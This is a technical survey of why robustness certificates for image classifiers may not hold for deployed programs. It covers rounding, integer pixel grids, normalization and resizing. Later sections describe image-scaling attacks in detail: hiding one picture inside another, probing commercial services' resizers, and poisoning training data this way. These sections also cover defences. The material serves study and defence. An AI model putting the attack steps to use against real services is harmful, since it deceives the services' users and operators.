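# The gap between a robustness certificate's input space and the deployed input pipeline

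## What a robustness certificate covers and what a deployed system receives

An attacker can often change how a neural network classifies an image by altering the pixels by amounts too small to see. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. Testing a network against known alterations does not show how it will respond to others, so some researchers work on proofs instead. A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same answer for every input in a stated set, usually all inputs within some distance of a given image. A program that searches for such proofs is called a verifier.

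Nearly all of these proofs concern a mathematical function on vectors of real numbers. A deployed system is a program that reads a file of integer pixel values, decodes it, resizes the image and runs the network in limited-precision arithmetic. The proof applies to the program only if further conditions hold, and these require separate checks.

### The object of the proof

The function f is the network computed in exact arithmetic. It takes a vector x of real numbers and returns one score per class. The predicted class is the one with the highest score.

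A certificate usually covers a ball, which is the set of all inputs within a distance ε of a centre. Under the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, each value may change by up to ε independently of the others. Under the L2 distance, which is ordinary Euclidean length, ε limits the combined size of the changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels substantially or all of them slightly.

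Let c be the class that f predicts at the centre and j any other class. The margin of c over j at x is f_c(x) − f_j(x). A certificate is a claim that all these margins stay positive throughout the ball. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, phrases this as a minimization in which the prediction is robust if the smallest margin in the ball is positive for every competing class. The minimization does not use the true label. As *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) stresses, a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, so a network that confidently mistakes a dog for a cat can have a valid certificate for that prediction.

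A sound verifier never declares a false property proved. A complete verifier, in exact arithmetic, proves every true property, while an incomplete one may return "unknown" for a robust network. The word "sound" is often used loosely, without specifying what the guarantee covers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that existing verifiers are sound only for the real-valued network f. A verifier's bounds can be correct for f and still exclude outputs that the deployed program produces.

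### Four ways to certify

Most verifiers target networks of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. With a fixed pattern of on and off units, f is linear and the smallest margin is easy to find, but the number of patterns can double with every unit. Some exact methods use a general-purpose logic or integer-programming solver. Others split the problem on one unit, compute a lower bound on the margin in each half, and drop any half where that bound is positive. These methods are complete, but the problem is NP-complete, and Li and colleagues put their practical limit at networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour images.

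Bound propagation gives up completeness for speed. In its simplest form, interval bound propagation, the verifier replaces each input value x with the interval from x − ε to x + ε and computes, layer by layer, an interval that must contain each unit's value. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) ranks this as the incomplete method that needs the least computation. The intervals are often far too wide because the method ignores the dependence between quantities computed from the same input. For a value a between 0 and 1, for example, it bounds a − a, which is always 0, by −1 and 1. Stronger versions carry linear functions of the input from layer to layer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines such linear bounds with branching,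 took first place in the field's annual competition.

If a function has Lipschitz constant L, moving its input by a distance d moves its output by at most L·d. For Euclidean distance, Brau and colleagues give the certified radius as the top score's margin over the runner-up, divided by √2·L. The √2 enters because the margin is a difference of two scores, which can change by up to √2 times the Euclidean change of the whole score vector. With L = 1 and a margin of 0.5, the radius is about 0.35, and computing it takes one ordinary evaluation of the network. The layers have to be designed to guarantee a known L, because a conventionally trained network has a Lipschitz constant but usually no useful estimate of it. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports designs of this kind with billions of parameters.

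Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing base network. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the base network on each noisy copy and takes the majority vote. The more lopsided the vote, the larger the certified radius. The method works with any base network, which is why it scales to ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. The certificate covers the voting classifier, not the base network, and it holds only with a stated probability, such as 99.9 percent, because a finite number of samples can only estimate the vote.

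### One photograph on its way to the network

A photograph might be stored as an 896×896 JPEG with 8 bits per colour value. The decoder expands the file into 2,408,448 whole numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel. A resizing routine then shrinks the picture to 224×224, which leaves one pixel for every sixteen in the original, or 150,528 numbers. The program divides each number by 255, subtracts a mean for its colour channel and divides by the channel's standard deviation. The resulting array of 32-bit floating-point numbers enters the first layer, and the network computes its scores in the same format.

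The JPEG file is the raw input, the final array is the network input, and everything in between is preprocessing. An ordinary certificate's ball is around the network input, so its radius depends on how that array is scaled. Suppose the channel mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.25. A pixel value of 200 becomes 0.784 after division by 255 and 1.137 after normalization. Normalization also increases a single step of the 8-bit value from 1/255 to 4/255, so someone who reads a radius at the wrong stage misjudges it by a factor of four. Many verification set-ups avoid this by folding the normalization into the first layer, which leaves the ball on the 0-to-1 scale. If the deployed program still normalizes in a separate step, its rounding differs slightly from that of the folded version.

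Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, treat resizing and normalization as an embedding function, which maps objects in the original problem to vectors that the network accepts. They use the term "embedding gap" for the difference between the properties of objects that users care about and the properties of vectors that verifiers prove.

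### Floating-point numbers and the order of a sum

A floating-point number consists of a significand multiplied by a power of two, with a fixed number of bits for each part. After every operation the hardware rounds the exact result to a number that the format can hold, normally the nearest. The unit roundoff u is the largest relative error of one such step. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, gives these constants for the three common formats:

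| Format | Significant bits | Unit roundoff | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 11 | 2^-11 | 5 × 10^-4 |
| float32 | 24 | 2^-24 | 6 × 10^-8 |
| float64 | 53 | 2^-53 | 1 × 10^-16 |

The relative bound fails at both ends of the range. Products very close to zero have a small absolute error instead, and results beyond the largest finite number overflow.

A single float32 rounding error is tiny, but the order of operations can magnify its effect. Just above 2^24 (16,777,216), neighbouring float32 numbers are 2 apart, so 2^24 + 1 falls midway between two of them, and the usual rule for ties rounds it down to 2^24. A float32 program that evaluates 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right therefore returns 0. The result is 1 in float64, or in float32 if the program subtracts before adding the 1.

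Networks consist largely of long sums, and their mathematical description doesn't specify the order of summation. Libraries order the sums for speed, and the order can change with the processor, the software version or the number of images in a batch. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, compared five PyTorch implementations of the same convolution, the basic operation of image networks, and found that the rounding errors already differed after the first layer. "The network in float32" can therefore mean several different programs that approximate the same function f.

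Some bounds hold for every order of addition, including a standard one that Murray uses. When a program adds n products, its result differs from the exact value by at most (1 + u)^n − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, apart from the small absolute term. A layer that reads 7×7 patches in three colours adds 147 products for each output, which makes the factor about nine millionths in float32 and about 7 percent in float16. Because the bound scales with absolute values, it can exceed the result when large terms cancel, as happened with 2^24. The bound also applies only to a plain sum of products. One of Jia and Rinard's five implementations uses the Winograd algorithm, which restructures the arithmetic to save multiplications and has larger errors, so it needs a separate analysis.

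### When the guarantee carries over

Let A be the set of raw inputs of concern, p the preprocessing that actually runs, B the certified ball, and r the running program that turns network inputs into scores. The guarantee transfers to the deployed system if three premises hold.

1. The certificate is true of f: for every x in B, f assigns class c.
2. Containment: for every raw input a in A, the network input p(a) lies in B.
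3. Execution agreement: everywhere in B that the program can receive an input, r assigns the same class as f.

Therefore the running system assigns class c to every raw input in A. Containment puts the corresponding network input in B, where f assigns c and r agrees with f. Cordeiro and colleagues split the proof of a complete program in a similar way. One lemma covers the network, a second extends the result through the embedding, and a third derives the consequence for the surrounding software. All three lemmas are about f, so none corresponds to the third premise, that r agrees with f.

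The first premise depends on the verifier, which is itself a numerical program. α,β-CROWN, for example, runs in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point, so careless rounding inside the tool could produce a "proof" of something false about f. A verifier can remove that risk by computing in exact rational arithmetic or by always rounding its bounds in the safe direction. Both remedies make the statement about f more reliable, but neither affects the third premise, because the deployed program still isn't f. Szász and colleagues emphasize this because readers tend to assume that a more precise verifier solves the problem. With randomized smoothing, the method itself also adds a small probability of error to the first premise, which carries over to the conclusion.

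Containment depends on A, which the certificate does not fix, so someone has to decide which files the system should withstand. Suppose it should withstand every decoded 896×896 array in which each value differs from the original photograph by at most one level, and the resizer averages blocks of sixteen pixels and rounds to whole numbers. Each average then differs from the original average by at most one level, because no value in the block differs by more. Rounding can shift each of the two averages by half a level, which adds at most one more level of difference. Floating-point scaling adds a few millionths. On the 0-to-1 scale, before normalization, an L∞ ball of radius 3/255 around the resized photograph is therefore wide enough for everything in A. At the normalized network input, where one level is 4/255 with the standard deviation of 0.25 used above, the certificate must cover a radius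 of 12/255. A different resizer or a larger A requires a new calculation.

Execution agreement needs a bound on rounding. Suppose that for every input in B, the running program's score for class i lies within d_i of the exact score, so that |r_i(x) − f_i(x)| ≤ d_i. In the worst case rounding lowers the winner's score by d_c and raises the competitor's by d_j. Hence

r_c(x) − r_j(x) ≥ (f_c(x) − d_c) − (f_j(x) + d_j) = (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) − (d_c + d_j).

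If the exact margin exceeds d_c + d_j for every competitor j throughout the ball, the running program also picks c. Suppose a verifier proves that the photograph's margin never drops below 0.08 in the ball, and an error analysis limits each score's deviation (d_c and d_j) to 0.03. The executed margin is then at least 0.02. The condition is sufficient but often stricter than necessary, since the two errors may well have the same sign and cancel when the scores are subtracted. A proof only that the margin is positive leaves no allowance for rounding, because the smallest margin could be 10^-9, which float32 rounding error can easily exceed.

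Murray uses the same idea in a check for Lipschitz certificates. The check takes the margin that the program computes at the centre and subtracts the largest drop that the Lipschitz constant allows within the ball. It then subtracts two bounds on the margin's rounding error, one for the centre and one for the rest of the ball. Both are needed because the Lipschitz constant applies only to f. It doesn't apply to the program because rounding can create a difference between two outputs that need not shrink as the inputs get closer. The first bound therefore covers the gap between the program's margin and f's at the centre, and the second covers that gap at every other point in the ball.

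If the summation order can vary from run to run, a single input can produce several different outputs. Szász and colleagues therefore let r(x) be the set of all possible outputs, and the deviation bounds must cover every output in that set.

### Mismatches that do no harm, and mismatches that do

The ball contains many inputs that no system will ever receive, such as pixels of value 127.4, arrays that no JPEG decodes to, brightness values below black or above white if the centre lies near the edge of the range, and real numbers that float32 cannot represent. Including them does not weaken a certificate, because a guarantee that holds for every point in the ball also holds for the part of the ball that a system can receive.

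A sound verifier must refuse a certificate even if the only misclassified points in the ball are ones that no file can produce. The user then goes without a guarantee that would have been true of the system. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no answer encoded as 0 or 1. Verification commonly relaxes this to the whole interval from 0 to 1, so the verifier must also handle meaningless inputs such as 0.97. They also cite benchmark cases in which a verifier's counterexample disappeared when the network ran in floating point.

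The guarantee can fail when the deployed set extends beyond the certified one, or when the program and f disagree inside it. Containment can fail without an attacker. If the team computed the certificate around an image resized by one library and the product uses another, the network receives a different input even when the photograph is unmodified, and any perturbation adds to that difference. Image-scaling attacks break containment deliberately by hiding one picture inside another so that it appears only after resizing. Execution agreement fails where rounding error exceeds the margin, and attackers can search for such points in ordinary networks. Changing the network after certification can also break the guarantee. If engineers convert the model or lower its precision, the first premise may still hold for the old f, but the third now requires that f to agree with a program derived from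 a different network.

### The implementation gap

Cordeiro and colleagues call the execution side of the problem the implementation gap. Verifiers usually read networks in ONNX, an exchange format, and conversion to ONNX is still largely manual and unverified. A proof about the ONNX file therefore may not hold for the original network. ONNX also doesn't specify the order of operations. Parallel hardware changes the order of sums, compilers choose among convolution algorithms according to load, runtimes merge layers, and mathematical libraries round functions such as the exponential differently. Some of these details exist only in low-level source code.

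The paper cites two earlier measurements of the effect's size. One study found a 2.9 percent difference in accuracy when it reproduced the same training run on different platforms, and another found a 6 percent difference across a whole image-recognition pipeline, including camera noise. These figures show that platforms matter, but they are poor guides to the danger for certificates because the first includes differences in training and the second includes differences in the images. Neither study measures how often rounding changes a fixed network's classification of a fixed input.

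Verifying the program code directly would avoid the gap in principle. *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) tests general software verifiers on 607 safety properties of 32 neural networks written in plain C. In a preliminary evaluation, the verifiers struggled to return correct verdicts, partly because they did not fully support the standard mathematical library and partly because the larger networks were too complex.

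The community's standards have started to reflect this difference. The first version of VNN-LIB, the language in which users write queries for verifiers, could not specify a query's number type. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) adds number types, including one called "real". A user who chooses "real" explicitly permits the verifier to treat the network as a real-valued function and accepts that the result may be wrong for the executed network. The declared type records whether anyone has claimed execution agreement, but does not establish it.

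The 2026 competition faced the same difficulty in judging counterexamples. The organizers evaluate each one in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU and accept it as a refutation only if it satisfies the original specification with no tolerance. If the input is valid and the output misses the specification by at most 10^-4, the tool still receives full points, but the organizers do not use the result against a rival that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise. It makes verdicts reproducible within the competition, but a point very close to the boundary may still change class under a different execution.

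## Whole-number pixels inside a real-valued ball

Each entry of an 8-bit image is one colour value of one pixel. On the 0-to-1 scale, every entry is a multiple of 1/255, and the step between neighbouring values is called one level. All 8-bit images of a given size therefore form a finite grid in the space of real vectors.

A certificate for a ball holds for all the whole-number points inside it, but a verifier's counterexample may lie between them. For example, a classifier might read a single pixel and err only if the value lies between 100.3 and 100.6. A verifier that examines the real interval from 98 to 102 correctly reports a counterexample, such as 100.4, although the classifier is right on all five whole numbers in the interval.

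*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) describes a complete verifier, now known as MIPVerify, that encodes the network as an optimization problem. Whole-number variables record which ReLUs are on, while the pixels remain real numbers. For one classifier of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the verifier found a counterexample within an L∞ distance of 0.1 for 4.38 percent of the samples and certified the rest. That distance is 25.5 pixel levels, so the certificates hold for every whole-number image within 25 levels of a certified sample. But the counterexamples may use pixel values between levels, so 4.38 percent is only an upper limit on the share of samples that have a whole-number counterexample.

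### Counting the images in a ball

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 entries. In an L∞ ball of radius 2/255, each entry can stay the same or move up or down by one or two levels, which gives it five possible values (fewer if it starts out nearly black or white). The ball therefore contains up to 5^3072 images, a number with 2,148 digits. That is too many to test one at a time, so a proof over the whole real-valued ball is useful even to someone who cares only about whole-number images.

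If the radius is below 1/255, the only 8-bit image in the ball is its centre. This also holds for L2 balls, because the smallest possible change, one entry by one level, has length 1/255. For these images, a certificate at such a radius adds nothing to evaluating f at the centre.

In larger L2 balls, the number of entries an attacker can change depends on how much each one changes. Murray uses a radius of 0.141 for CIFAR-10, which is 35.955 levels. An image lies in this ball if the squares of its level changes add up to at most 35.955², or about 1,292.8. So up to 1,292 entries, 42 percent of the total, can change by one level each. Alternatively, a single entry can change by up to 35 levels, since 35² is 1,225.

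### Images on the edge

The fraction 2/255 has no exact binary form, just as 1/3 has no exact decimal form. Many images lie exactly two levels from the centre, on the surface of the ball, and rounding can move them inside or outside the ball.

Suppose an entry is 126 in the original image and 128 in the altered one. A float32 program rounds 126/255, 128/255 and the radius 2/255 separately. When it subtracts the two stored pixel values, it gets 0.00784316659, but the stored radius is 0.00784313772, so a distance check places the altered image outside the ball. If the program instead adds the stored radius to the stored value of 126/255, the result rounds to exactly the stored value of 128/255, and the image is inside. Szász and colleagues mention this ambiguity when they define the deployed problem, noting that the set of points in the domain may depend on the verification algorithm. They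 set it aside by defining the domain as the representable points of the exact ball.

Rounding the radius to 0.0078 is a worse mistake, because 0.0078 is only 1.989 levels. The ball then lets each entry change by at most one level in either direction, so it holds at most 3^3072 images.

The remedy is to certify a slightly larger radius, such as 2.1/255. Every entry changes by a whole number of levels, so the larger ball contains the same images as the ball of radius 2/255, with room for rounding at the edge. However, the verifier must prove a stronger claim about f, and it may fail on a few more inputs. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) give a rough idea of this effect in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*. They ran DeepPoly, an incomplete verifier, on MNIST with radii of 0.3 and 76/255. These two balls contain the same images, because 0.3 is 76.5 levels. The rate that they count as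 success against the network was 45 percent at 0.3 and 44 percent at 76/255.

A user has to choose the radius of an L2 ball with more care because the possible distances are closer together. Squared distances in levels are whole numbers, so the next possible distance after √1292 is √1293, only 0.014 of a level farther out. That gap is still wider than the rounding error in the stored pixel values.

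### Radii in the wrong units

Normalization stretches distances by a different factor in each colour channel if the standard deviations differ. With standard deviations of 0.20 for red, 0.25 for green and 0.40 for blue, an L∞ ball of radius 2/255 becomes a box that extends 10/255 from its centre in each red entry, 8/255 in each green entry and 5/255 in each blue entry. An L2 ball becomes an ellipsoid, stretched most along the red entries.

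A verifier that draws an ordinary ball around the normalized array certifies a different shape from a ball around the original pixels. To cover every pixel change of up to two levels, an L∞ ball around the normalized array needs a radius of 10/255, because the channel with the smallest standard deviation requires it. That radius also covers blue changes of four levels, twice the intended limit. The verifier avoids this excess if it folds the normalization into the first layer.

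Mistaking a radius on the normalized input for a pixel radius can greatly overstate what a certificate covers. With the same standard deviations, a normalized radius of 2/255 allows changes of at most 0.4 levels in red, 0.5 in green and 0.8 in blue. Pixel levels are whole numbers, so the certificate covers only the original image. A pixel radius of 2/255 would cover up to 5^3072 images.

Scalings vary even between copies of the same network. Bu and colleagues list three used for ImageNet classifiers, two of them for Inception-v3. The table adds the plain 0-to-1 scale and a channel with a standard deviation of 0.25. In the table, i is the 8-bit value.

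| Scaling | One level equals | Whole levels within an L∞ radius of 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| i/255 | 1/255 | 2 |
| i/255 − 0.5 (Inception-v3 in the attack tool ZOO) | 1/255 | 2 |
| 2i/255 − 1 (Inception-v3 in the Keras library) | 2/255 | 1 |
| i − mean (VGG and ResNet in Keras) | 1 | 0 |
| (i/255 − mean)/0.25 | 4/255 | 0 |

Bu and colleagues propose measuring distances between the integer images themselves. A radius in levels has the same meaning under every scaling.

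### Counterexamples that vanish in the file

Saving a real-valued counterexample as an image requires rounding its pixel values to whole numbers, and the rounded image may no longer be a counterexample. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) searched for adversarial examples over the reals and rounded the result. If rounding made the attack worse, they repaired it by changing one pixel value at a time. They expected rounding to weaken the attack only slightly.

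Bu and colleagues measured much larger losses when they ran 20 published tools and rounded the outputs. The success rate of the public implementation of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on ImageNet fell from 100 to 10 percent. The success rate of verifiers' counterexamples on MNIST also fell, from 100 to 46 percent for Planet and from 42 percent to zero for MIPVerify. The datasets and settings differed between tools, so the figures can't be used to rank them. They support the paper's theoretical point that a verifier that is complete for real-valued inputs can be incomplete for images.

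Classifiers usually tolerate rounding well, so it may seem odd that it does so much damage. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, modelled rounding error as random noise of up to half a step. They estimated that random noise typically has to be about √d times as large as a worst-case change to alter the class, where d is the number of input entries. In their ImageNet tests, most images kept their label even after quantization to 3 bits.

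Rounding an attack is different because the rounding error depends on the attacker's changes. If every change is smaller than half a level, rounding restores the original image exactly. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, show this with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every entry by the same amount in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. Rounding cancels the attack when that amount is below half a level, and enlarges every change to a full level when it is between half a level and one. For random-direction changes to ImageNet-size images, they calculate that rounding shrinks the total change when its root mean square is below about 0.28 levels.

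Even if a counterexample fails after rounding, another whole-number image in the ball may still fool the network. Each entry could round up or down, so an attack on n entries has about 2^n candidate images, and rounding to the nearest whole number tests only one of them. Bonnet and colleagues choose among the candidates by weighing the total change against the network's preference for the correct class. They approximate that preference with its gradient, which lets them decide each entry separately. They then use a binary search to look for the smallest weight on fooling the network that still produces an adversarial image. On ImageNet this took at most 18 evaluations of the network.

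Against the classifier ResNet-18, plain rounding ruined the four attacks compared, while the gradient-guided method kept their success rates close to the real-valued ones. In another example, a network trained to resist attacks was given a photograph of a baseball altered by a root mean square of 9.84 levels, and went back to classifying it as "baseball" after plain rounding. With the gradient-guided method, the network classified it as "golf ball", although the alteration was slightly smaller, at 9.68 levels.

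Later work follows both routes to whole-number attacks. *DMS* (2024) also uses the gradient to decide how to round. Bu and colleagues search the integer grid from the start, using only the network's class probabilities and not its gradient, and report success rates close to 100 percent. These attacks matter for inputs that a verifier did not certify, where an actual adversarial image may or may not exist. They do not affect the validity of a correct certificate for f.

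### Verifiers with integer pixels

A verifier can settle those cases by searching only the grid, with a whole-number variable for each entry. Existing tools of this kind mostly handle networks that themselves compute with integers. *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) translates such a network into linear constraints on integers, with 8-bit inputs and a whole-number radius. The encoding is sound and complete for the integer network, so every counterexample is a valid integer input. The network's largest robust radius is also a whole number, which the tool finds by binary search. Tests reached a radius of 30 on small networks, with fewer than 900 neurons, for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

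The edge problem remains with whole-number variables if the user starts from a real-valued radius. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2023) uses variables for the input after quantization, so the user must also quantize the limits of the ball, and rounding a limit inward drops a level from the ball.

*On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025) studies networks whose weights are −1, 0 or 1 and whose hidden units output one of two values. It represents each input entry x by an integer y = q·x, where q is 255 for 8-bit pixels, and keeps the distance limit as a separate constraint. The same formulation therefore works for L1, L2 and L∞, although L2 makes the constraint quadratic.

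An ordinary CIFAR-10 network would need 3,072 integer variables in addition to the on-off variables for its ReLUs. Rounding the verifier's counterexample and running the network on the result takes less computation. If the radius of an L∞ ball is a whole number of pixel levels, rounding an entry up or down never takes it out of the ball. Rounding can move an image out of an L2 ball, so the user has to check the distance again. An adversarial image found this way proves that the ball contains a whole-number adversarial image, but one may still exist if rounding doesn't find it.

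Exhaustive search becomes practical when only a few parameters vary. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) considers, for example, rotations by any angle between −10° and 10°. The angle is continuous, but the rotated image has whole-number pixel coordinates and values, so these rotations can produce only finitely many different images. The method computes a set of critical angles that produces all of them and tests each image.

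### Where the grid ends

The grid argument depends on every input reaching the network through an 8-bit file. Bonnet and colleagues criticize a 2017 attack competition for letting attackers choose arbitrary float32 values, since someone attacking a photo-tagging service has to upload a file. But a service that accepts floating-point arrays directly lacks this protection unless it checks that the values lie on the grid. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise, which moves inputs off the grid by design.

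Tabular data often has no natural grid, as in Murray's example of HIGGS, a classification task. Without a smallest step between values, there is no gap between the edge of the ball and the possible inputs outside it, and no reason to dismiss a counterexample as an input that could never arrive.

An analyst can impose a grid on continuous data, but the grid is then part of the method, not a property of the input. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) estimates how many inputs violate a safety property, for networks including those of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. It rounds inputs to three decimal places as a compromise between accuracy and time. On one property, the interval around the estimate was 64.8 percent wide with one decimal place, 2.83 percent with three and 2.2 percent with five. Discretizing is riskier for a yes-or-no proof, because a violation can lie between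 the grid points. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) objects to discretizing a continuous input space for this reason.

Raw sensor readings may still be whole numbers, but their steps are often finer than those of 8-bit pixels. A 12-bit sensor distinguishes 4,096 values, so a radius of 2/255 of the full range allows 32 steps in each direction instead of the two allowed at 8 bits, and a ball with a radius below 1/255 can contain points other than its centre. If the camera software has already corrected the readings in floating point, the number format determines the spacing.

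Resizing has a similar effect on ordinary photographs. Bonnet and colleagues point out that an image the classifier shrinks internally need not be rounded to whole numbers before it enters the network. If a resizer averages sixteen 8-bit values and keeps the fraction, the result can be any multiple of one sixteenth of a level. The raw file is still on the 8-bit grid, but the certified ball surrounds the resized array, so a counterexample with a pixel value of 127.4375 may well come from an actual photograph.

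## Resizing and image-scaling attacks

A resizer computes each pixel of the small image as a weighted sum of pixels in the large one. The weights depend on the resizing method and the two image sizes, but not on the pixel values. For one colour channel of the 896×896 photograph, let x be the list of pixel values and M the matrix of weights, with one row for each pixel of the 224×224 image, so that the small image is Mx. If an attacker adds δ to the photograph, the small image becomes Mx + Mδ, so the network input changes by Mδ, apart from rounding and clipping at black and white.

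Containment depends on how large Mδ can be relative to δ. The largest possible ratio of their norms is the resizer's enlargement factor, which differs between L∞ and L2.

### How much a resizer can enlarge a change

Pixel i of the small image changes by the sum of M_ij·δ_j over all source pixels j. If no source pixel changes by more than ε, this sum is at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights in row i. An attacker reaches this limit by adding ε to every source pixel with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every one with a negative weight. The L∞ factor is therefore the largest row sum of absolute weights. Each row's weights add up to 1, which keeps a uniformly grey image at the same brightness. This means the factor exceeds 1 only if some weights are negative.

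For L2, the factor is the operator norm of M, the largest value of ‖Mδ‖/‖δ‖ in Euclidean length. At a four-to-one reduction, no resizer in the table below uses the same source pixel for two outputs, so the norm is the length of the longest row (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). Resizers that smooth over wider areas use the same source pixel for more than one output, so their norm depends on the whole matrix.

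Under the usual alignment, the centre of each new pixel falls in the middle of a 4×4 block of old ones. Along one axis, the four old pixels lie at distances 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 from that centre. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one of the two middle pixels, and bilinear resizing weights them 1/2 each. Bicubic resizing takes its weights from a cubic curve. With the curve's parameter at −0.75, a pixel at distance t has weight 1.25t³ − 2.25t² + 1 up to t = 1, and −0.75(t³ − 5t² + 8t − 4) between 1 and 2. The four weights are therefore −3/32, 19/32, 19/32 and −3/32.

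The absolute values of these weights add up to 44/32 = 1.375, and their squares add up to 740/1024, or about 0.723. In two dimensions, each weight is the product of a horizontal and a vertical weight, so the L∞ factor is 1.375², or about 1.89. The squares in a full row add up to 0.723², which gives an L2 factor of about 0.72.

| Resizer, 896 to 224, without anti-aliasing | Pixels read per block of 16 | L∞ factor | L2 factor | Smallest RMS change to the photograph per unit of RMS change in the small image |
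|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Bilinear | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bicubic, parameter −0.75 | 16 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Area averaging | 16 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

If an attacker can change each value in the photograph by two levels, bicubic resizing can turn that into a change of 3.78 levels in a network input value, before rounding. With the other three resizing methods, the change never exceeds two levels.

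The last column applies to an attacker who wants a particular change in the small image and looks for the least conspicuous way to cause it. The L2 norm of the smallest suitable δ is that of the desired change divided by the L2 factor, but the root-mean-square (RMS) change averages over 16 times as many pixels. The RMS change in the photograph is therefore 1/(4 × L2 factor) times that in the small image, if pixel values do not hit black or white. This ratio is 1/4 for nearest neighbour and 1 for area averaging.

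Bicubic resizing reads every pixel but still gives an attacker more influence over the output than bilinear resizing, which reads only a quarter of them. The four central pixels of each block have a combined weight of 1.41, while the other twelve have mostly negative weights that sum to −0.41. An attacker can control the output by changing the central pixels strongly and the rest slightly.

### A wolf inside a sheep

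An image-scaling attack uses this leverage to hide one picture in another. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) start with a source picture for people to see and a target picture for the network to receive. They look for the smallest change to the source, in Euclidean length, that brings every value of the resized image within a set tolerance of the target, 1 percent of the full range in their tests. Common libraries resize first along one axis and then along the other. The attack reverses that order and splits the problem into one small quadratic program for each column and row.

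The attacker needs to know the resizing weights. For open-source libraries they are in the code, but the attacker can also recover them without reading it. An image that is white along its diagonal and black everywhere else is a scaled identity matrix, so resizing it along one axis returns the weights for that axis, rounded to 8-bit precision.

In the paper's main example, a 672×224 image shows sheep. When the deep-learning framework Caffe shrinks it to 224×224, the result shows a wolf, which the classifier labels "White Wolf". The attack worked against the default resizers of Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch. Xiao and colleagues had not confirmed that it worked against area averaging or Lanczos, a method with a wider kernel.

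Commercial services do not disclose their input size or resizer, so an attack on them begins by probing for both. The researchers considered 100 input sizes and six resizers. Each test image hid four pictures, each of which appears under only one combination of size and resizer, so the probing takes at most 150 queries. They then hid a sheep in 935 photographs of other things. The services of Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent classified every photograph as a sheep or goat with the highest confidence. Microsoft Azure tagged more than 60 percent of them "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9.

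*Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) applies the method to training images. The manipulation becomes visible only after downscaling, so a person who checks the original images misses it.

### Which resizers resist

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, trace the weakness to the scaling ratio β, which is the old width divided by the new one, and the kernel width σ, which is the number of source pixels per axis that contribute to an output pixel. A square resize reads at most (σ/β)² of the source pixels. For β = 4 and the widths 1, 2 and 4 of nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing, this gives the 1, 4 and 16 pixels per block in the table. The attacker controls β by choosing the size of the upload. At β = 10, even bicubic resizing reads at most 16 percent of the photograph.

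OpenCV and TensorFlow kept these widths fixed in the versions the paper examined. Pillow widens its kernel in proportion to β for every method except nearest neighbour. Area averaging widens its kernel this way in all three libraries.

To test the difference, Quiring and colleagues made attack images from 600 ImageNet pairs with scaling ratios between 2 and 10. The resized images nearly always fooled the VGG19 classifier with every library, and the lowest success rate was 87 percent, for Pillow's bilinear resizer. An attack also has to escape notice, so the researchers showed samples to 36 people. For OpenCV and TensorFlow, most attacks went unnoticed at ratios above 5. For Pillow's bilinear and bicubic resizers, the participants always saw the hidden picture.

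The researchers then attacked the resistant methods with full knowledge of how those methods work. Limiting the attack on Pillow to less visible changes cut its success rate to zero for bilinear resizing and 0.83 percent for bicubic. An attacker could always produce the target against area averaging, but only by overwriting the source. The gentler of two strategies left an average similarity of 8.6 decibels between the source and attack images, or an RMS change of about 95 levels. This agrees with the 1 in the last column of the table. Choosing a source that already resembled the target helped, but the target remained visible.

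Area averaging leaves traces of the attack in the small image, so the classifier doesn't always recover the right answer. The paper's second defence repairs the photograph before resizing. It replaces each pixel that the resizer will read with the median of the pixels in a surrounding window that the resizer won't read. This stopped every standard attack and restored the original prediction for at least 99.6 percent of the attack images. An attacker who knows about the filter has to change a large share of the pixels in each window. The success rate stayed low until the attack could change about 40 percent of them, and changing 20 percent already left clear traces.

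A faster variant picks a random neighbour instead of the median. It protects against hidden pictures but is poorly suited to a certificate around a single network input, because the same photograph produces a different input on every run. The median filter is deterministic, and changing each pixel by at most ε changes each median by at most ε, so the filter does not add to the L∞ factor of the resizer that follows it.

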